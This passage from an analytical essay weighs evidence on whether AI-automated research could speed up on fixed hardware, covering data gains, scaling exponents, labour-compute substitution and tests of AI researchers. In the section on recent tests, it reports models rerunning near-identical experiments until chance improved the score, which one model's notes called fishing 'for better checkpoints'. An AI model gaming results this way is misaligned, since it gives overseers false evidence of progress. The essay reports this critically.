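Gundlach and colleagues compare models by their loss on one fixed dataset, so their experiments cannot detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the measured improvement, though algorithmic changes have recently begun to contribute more. Ho finds the argument fairly convincing. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs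 are not that different. Over the same years, developers moved from largely uncurated web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a representative public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it only about 15-fold, not the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give, so the gains overlap here too. These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' because the comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so leaves out the change that dominates their total.

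If gains from data don't depend on growing compute, more of the historical progress would still have happened with hardware fixed, and f would be higher. Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5-fold below the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues. If better data explained the whole shortfall and were worth the same at every scale, f with compute held at 10^16 FLOP would rise from 0.37 to 0.49, just above the break-even point. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Data work may also suit automated researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that much of the past progress came from changes that an AI could test by training on different data and comparing the results.

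These gains may not carry over to the frontier. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, but a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helps at small scale but hurts with enough compute. Also, most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can gain only a limited amount by selecting from a fixed stock.

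Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. In the historical data this looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, but it was possible only because BERT already existed. If the largest training run stops growing, distillation can make copies of the best system that need less compute to run, but Ho notes that it doesn't produce higher capabilities with the same compute. Estimates of r that include distilled models therefore overstate how quickly the best systems would improve.

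### Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

The 88 percent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, while acknowledging that its dependence on scale is uncertain. Forethought points to two other papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20, so the size of the gain is less certain than its growth with compute. If they are right, even more of the measured progress came from scaling up existing methods. But a developer with its hardware frozen at 10^22 FLOP would still have gained 7-fold immediately by adopting a design that saves 7-fold at that scale, so a higher scale-dependent share doesn't necessarily mean a lower f.

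Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining, but many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked. Forethought suspects that these gains depend strongly on scale, because training can only reinforce a model that sometimes succeeds, and because small models stop improving early. Nobody has published a curve showing how the compute saving from reinforcement learning changes with scale, so we can't calculate f for the methods that have recently mattered most.

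## Whether better exponents would speed up self-improvement more

Suppose the largest possible training run stays at 10^25 FLOP and AI systems take over the search for better methods. They could look for constant-factor gains or for better exponents. The calculations below illustrate the difference with hypothetical discoveries. The calculations start from a scaling exponent a of 0.05 and assume that the scaling lines of all the methods cross at 10^17 FLOP, so the frontier run uses 10^8 times as much compute as the crossover point.

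### One discovery, then several

Raising a from 0.05 to 0.06 multiplies effective compute by 40 at this scale, which is more than five doublings of S. But the jump happens only once. The discovery doesn't change p or β, so r stays the same, and a loop that was already slowing down keeps slowing down. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the better software makes research about 20 percent faster, the same speedup that a constant-factor gain of 40 would give.

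The higher exponent also makes later discoveries worth a little more. If the next method doubles the efficiency of every run, the original method would need 2.3 times the compute to match the improvement, because 2^(0.06/0.05) is about 2.3. So progress is faster by a fixed percentage from then on, if later discoveries are no harder to find.

The effect of a series of exponent improvements depends on whether each one adds a fixed amount to a or raises it by a fixed percentage. If each discovery adds 0.01 to a, each multiplies effective compute by 40, so the series acts like a series of constant-factor gains. If each discovery raises a by 20 percent, each gain is larger than the last. The first multiplies effective compute by 40, the second by 83 and the third by about 200. Together they take effective compute from 10^8 to 10^13.8 times the crossover, while three 40-fold gains would take it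 to 10^12.8.

The improvements compound only when measured in the original method's compute. Compared with the method just before it, each 20 percent improvement is worth the same factor of 40, because actual compute hasn't changed. The original method is the better baseline if an AI's research ability depends on its loss, since a given loss always corresponds to the same amount of that method's compute. But Ord warns that the choice of measure can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved roughly exponentially.

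### Percentage gains in the research law

Now suppose that research effort buys percentage increases in a, where it used to buy doublings of S. Write K for ln(C/C×), which is 18.4 in this example, and set S to 1 at the start. The logarithm of effective compute, relative to the crossover, is then K + ln S. It is also proportional to a, so raising a by 1 percent raises K + ln S by 1 percent. That is worth more doublings the larger S already is, and the research law becomes

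growth rate of S ∝ S^(p − β) × (K + ln S)

The first factor is the usual balance between a growing workforce and ideas that get harder to find. The second factor, which is new, rises from 18.4 at the start to 29.9 once software has improved 100,000-fold, so by then a given percentage gain is worth 1.6 times as much.

Progress accelerates at first if β − p is less than 1/K. With p at 0.3, r has to exceed only about 0.85 instead of 1. Better exponents help less as S grows, because each further doubling adds proportionally less to K + ln S. After a 10-billion-fold improvement, the threshold rises to 0.93. Better exponents also help less when p is higher. With the value of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold starts at 0.96, only slightly below 1.

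The table compares the two kinds of progress over a 100,000-fold improvement in software, with p at 0.3 and the same starting pace. Times are in multiples of the initial doubling time.

| r | Time with constant-factor gains | Time with percentage gains in a | Final pace with constant-factor gains | Final pace with percentage gains in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 38 | 28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
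| 1 | 17 | 13 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The final pace is measured relative to the starting pace. Percentage gains in *a* shorten the time taken to reach it by between a fifth and a little over a quarter. The value of *r* matters more. Raising *r* from 0.7 to 1.2 cuts the time to about a third in either column, and the evidence doesn't rule out either value.

If r is exactly 1, S increases at a rate proportional to S × (K + ln S). This is essentially a case that Ord analyses, in which the level of AI, A, increases at a rate proportional to A log A. Such growth eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The case is a narrow one, because a rate proportional to A raised to any power above 1 does lead to infinity in finite time. Ord gets the logarithm from a different source, such as researchers who each become slightly more productive as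 their numbers grow, and notes that a small change in how fast ideas get harder to find would change the type of growth. Similarly, the equation here again has S reaching infinity at a finite date if r is slightly above 1, while progress eventually slows if r is slightly below 1.

The slowdown could come very late. With r at 0.9, the pace slowly rises by about 11 percent until software has improved 100,000-fold, then begins to fall. Anyone measuring the loop during that period would see mild acceleration and might conclude that r was above 1. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

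### Limits on the calculation

The most doubtful assumption is that the same effort always produces the same percentage increase in a. The total rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured between the LSTM and the modern Transformer equals slightly less than two 20 percent gains, and most of it came from a single change of architecture. If each percentage gain takes more effort than the last, so that equal effort only adds equal amounts to a, the extra factor of K + ln S disappears and the original research law applies again. Some theoretical work also attributes the exponent mainly to the structure of the training data, in which case new architectures may not be able to raise it much.

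The advantage of exponent gains also looks larger in effective compute than in loss. At the start, reducible loss is 40 percent of its value at the crossover. Three 40-fold gains would lower it to 23 percent, and three 20 percent gains in a would lower it to 20 percent. The tenfold difference in effective compute is therefore a difference of three percentage points in reducible loss, and it is an even smaller share of total loss, which includes a fixed floor.

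How much a better exponent matters depends on how capability responds to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. Its main estimates assume that new methods only shift the line, adding the same amount of capability at every compute budget. If new methods make the line steeper, the capability gained at fixed compute can be much larger for a developer with a larger budget. On this scale, three successive gains of equal percentage in the exponent a would each add more capability than the last, while three equal constant-factor gains would each add the same amount.

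But nobody knows how much more research a given gain in capability would produce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers one case in which capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute and another in which exponential growth in effective compute brings only linear gains, and treats anything in between as possible. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that excels at work whose quality is hard to score automatically. Choosing which research questions to pursue is plausibly work of that kind.

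A developer could instead use a better exponent to run more researchers of the same quality. Matching the old performance would take about 22 times less training compute, compared with 40 times less after a constant-factor gain of 40. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so the same chips could run about five times as many copies with the better exponent and about six times as many with the constant-factor gain. Both increases are well short of the 40-fold larger workforce assumed in the research law. The better exponent gives the smaller increase because its advantage shrinks when the developer trains smaller models.

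### Finding better exponents in small experiments

All of this assumes that AI researchers can find better exponents without more compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest essay published by Epoch AI, Henry Josephson argues that this would be difficult. Josephson divides past discoveries into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm in small models. According to Josephson, the largest advances, above all the Transformer, were compute-dependent and needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate".

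In the underlying study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used published results to estimate efficiency gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts designs. They estimated gains of less than twofold each for layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which they classed as compute-independent. They also trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent changes to the attention mechanism made the smaller model less efficient, at 0.67 and 0.52 times the baseline, but nearly matched the baseline in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96 times.

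These experiments are weak evidence for the essay's claim. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the combined gain from the compute-independent methods also changed with scale, falling from 3.5 to 1.8. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention, one of the two compute-dependent changes, reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should give a gain above 1 by the study's definition. The other, multi-query attention, mainly makes trained models more efficient to run, but the experiments measured only training.

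Critics objected more fundamentally that the essay confuses whether a method helps more at large scale with whether researchers need large runs to discover it. The original Transformer paper reported training runs of 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to Sanderson and colleagues' own figures. A modern run of 10^26 FLOP uses several million times as much compute as the larger of these. Mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention also first appeared in small models. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often identify compute-dependent methods in smaller experiments, which removes much of the support for the essay's conclusion. The critics conceded that recent, unpublished methods might be harder to predict from small runs.

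Josephson also reports Davidson's objection that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal which methods improve with scale. This is a good argument that companies with more chips have an advantage, but a weaker argument against a software intelligence explosion, in which the leading company keeps all its chips.

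Larger improvements in the exponent can be detected with smaller experiments. In the example above, an exponent of 0.06 would give about 4.5 percent lower reducible loss than one of 0.05 after a hundredfold increase in compute from the crossover, which careful experimenters should be able to detect. If the exponent rose only to 0.051, the difference would be less than half a percent, and slightly better training settings for one of the two methods could easily hide it. Small runs can therefore reveal another change as large as the Transformer, but detecting a series of small improvements in the exponent would probably require larger runs or many repetitions.

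### How well labour can replace experiments

If finding better exponents does take experiments near the frontier, extra AI labour may be of little use. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. This measures how readily companies replace labour with compute when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If the elasticity is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

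The estimated elasticity was 2.58 with raw research compute as the input, and −0.10 with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The results differ because the price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest models rose faster than wages as those models grew.

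Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The higher estimate is also less robust than they suggest. They say that labour and raw compute remain substitutes in every check they tried, but one check that calculates compute prices differently gives an elasticity of 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

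The second specification would be bad news for self-improvement even if AI kept finding percentage gains in a. Once the number of experiments limits research, more AI labour stops increasing the pace, and the law above becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(−β) × (K + ln S)

This accelerates at first only if β is below 0.054, but Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a β of 0.25. Better algorithms wouldn't relieve the shortage, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on how effective the experiments are relative to the largest training runs, and better algorithms improve both.

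Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers extrapolating from small runs. If researchers can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed improvement of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments could keep rising on the same chips. Extrapolating well depends largely on measuring scaling exponents accurately, so getting better at predicting exponents might matter more to self-improvement than improving any one of them.

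### What AI researchers have found so far

Recent tests suggest that AI systems are still poor at inventing training methods. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a method of post-training, the training done after a model has learned from text. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The target was self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent method devised by humans that neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

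GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, or 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for its slower training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still couldn't fully match the human method even though their training data probably described it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

The test used one method at one scale and did not directly measure scaling exponents. In one of the failures, both of the original models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. This would be especially damaging in a search for better exponents, because a researcher who did the same when comparing scaling curves could get a steeper slope from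 noise, and the false gain would grow with every order of magnitude of extrapolation.

The company Prime Intellect ran a similar test, in which AI agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could find better exponents, because the test uses only one small scale.

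### Two ways to read the history

Even if AI becomes a much better researcher, past scale-dependent gains don't clearly show how fast AI research would progress on fixed hardware. Forethought's notes on the subject describe a scenario in which each scale of compute makes its own set of discoveries possible. In that scenario, researchers exhaust the discoveries available at their current scale, and larger training runs make new ones available.

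If the pools are alike, this picture lowers the forecast, because past progress depended partly on opening new pools and fixed hardware prevents that. Davidson and Houlden's 9/16 correction is made for the same reason.

The same picture could raise the forecast if the pools of good ideas at different compute scales differ in size. The number of good ideas available at 10^18 FLOP may be a poor guide to the number at 10^27, and Forethought suggests that many algorithms unavailable at 10^27 might be available in an explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP. For this to speed up progress, the pool at the final scale would have to be unusually large and still mostly unexplored when hardware stopped growing. That is more likely if hardware stops growing soon after a rapid expansion than if researchers have already spent years at the same scale.

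The first reading has better evidence because it rests on measured progress. Forethought argues for richer pools at larger scales mostly by analogy. For instance, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that no other primate's can. The pools may differ, which is a good reason to widen the range of forecasts in both directions but a weak reason to raise the central estimate.

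Forethought also argues that larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers could hardly miss the difference. AI researchers with mediocre judgement might therefore do well if hardware is already at a very large scale when it stops growing. After that, however, they could no longer rely on ever larger runs to make a method's advantage clearer, and would have to recognise the remaining methods from whatever advantage appears in runs that existing hardware can support.
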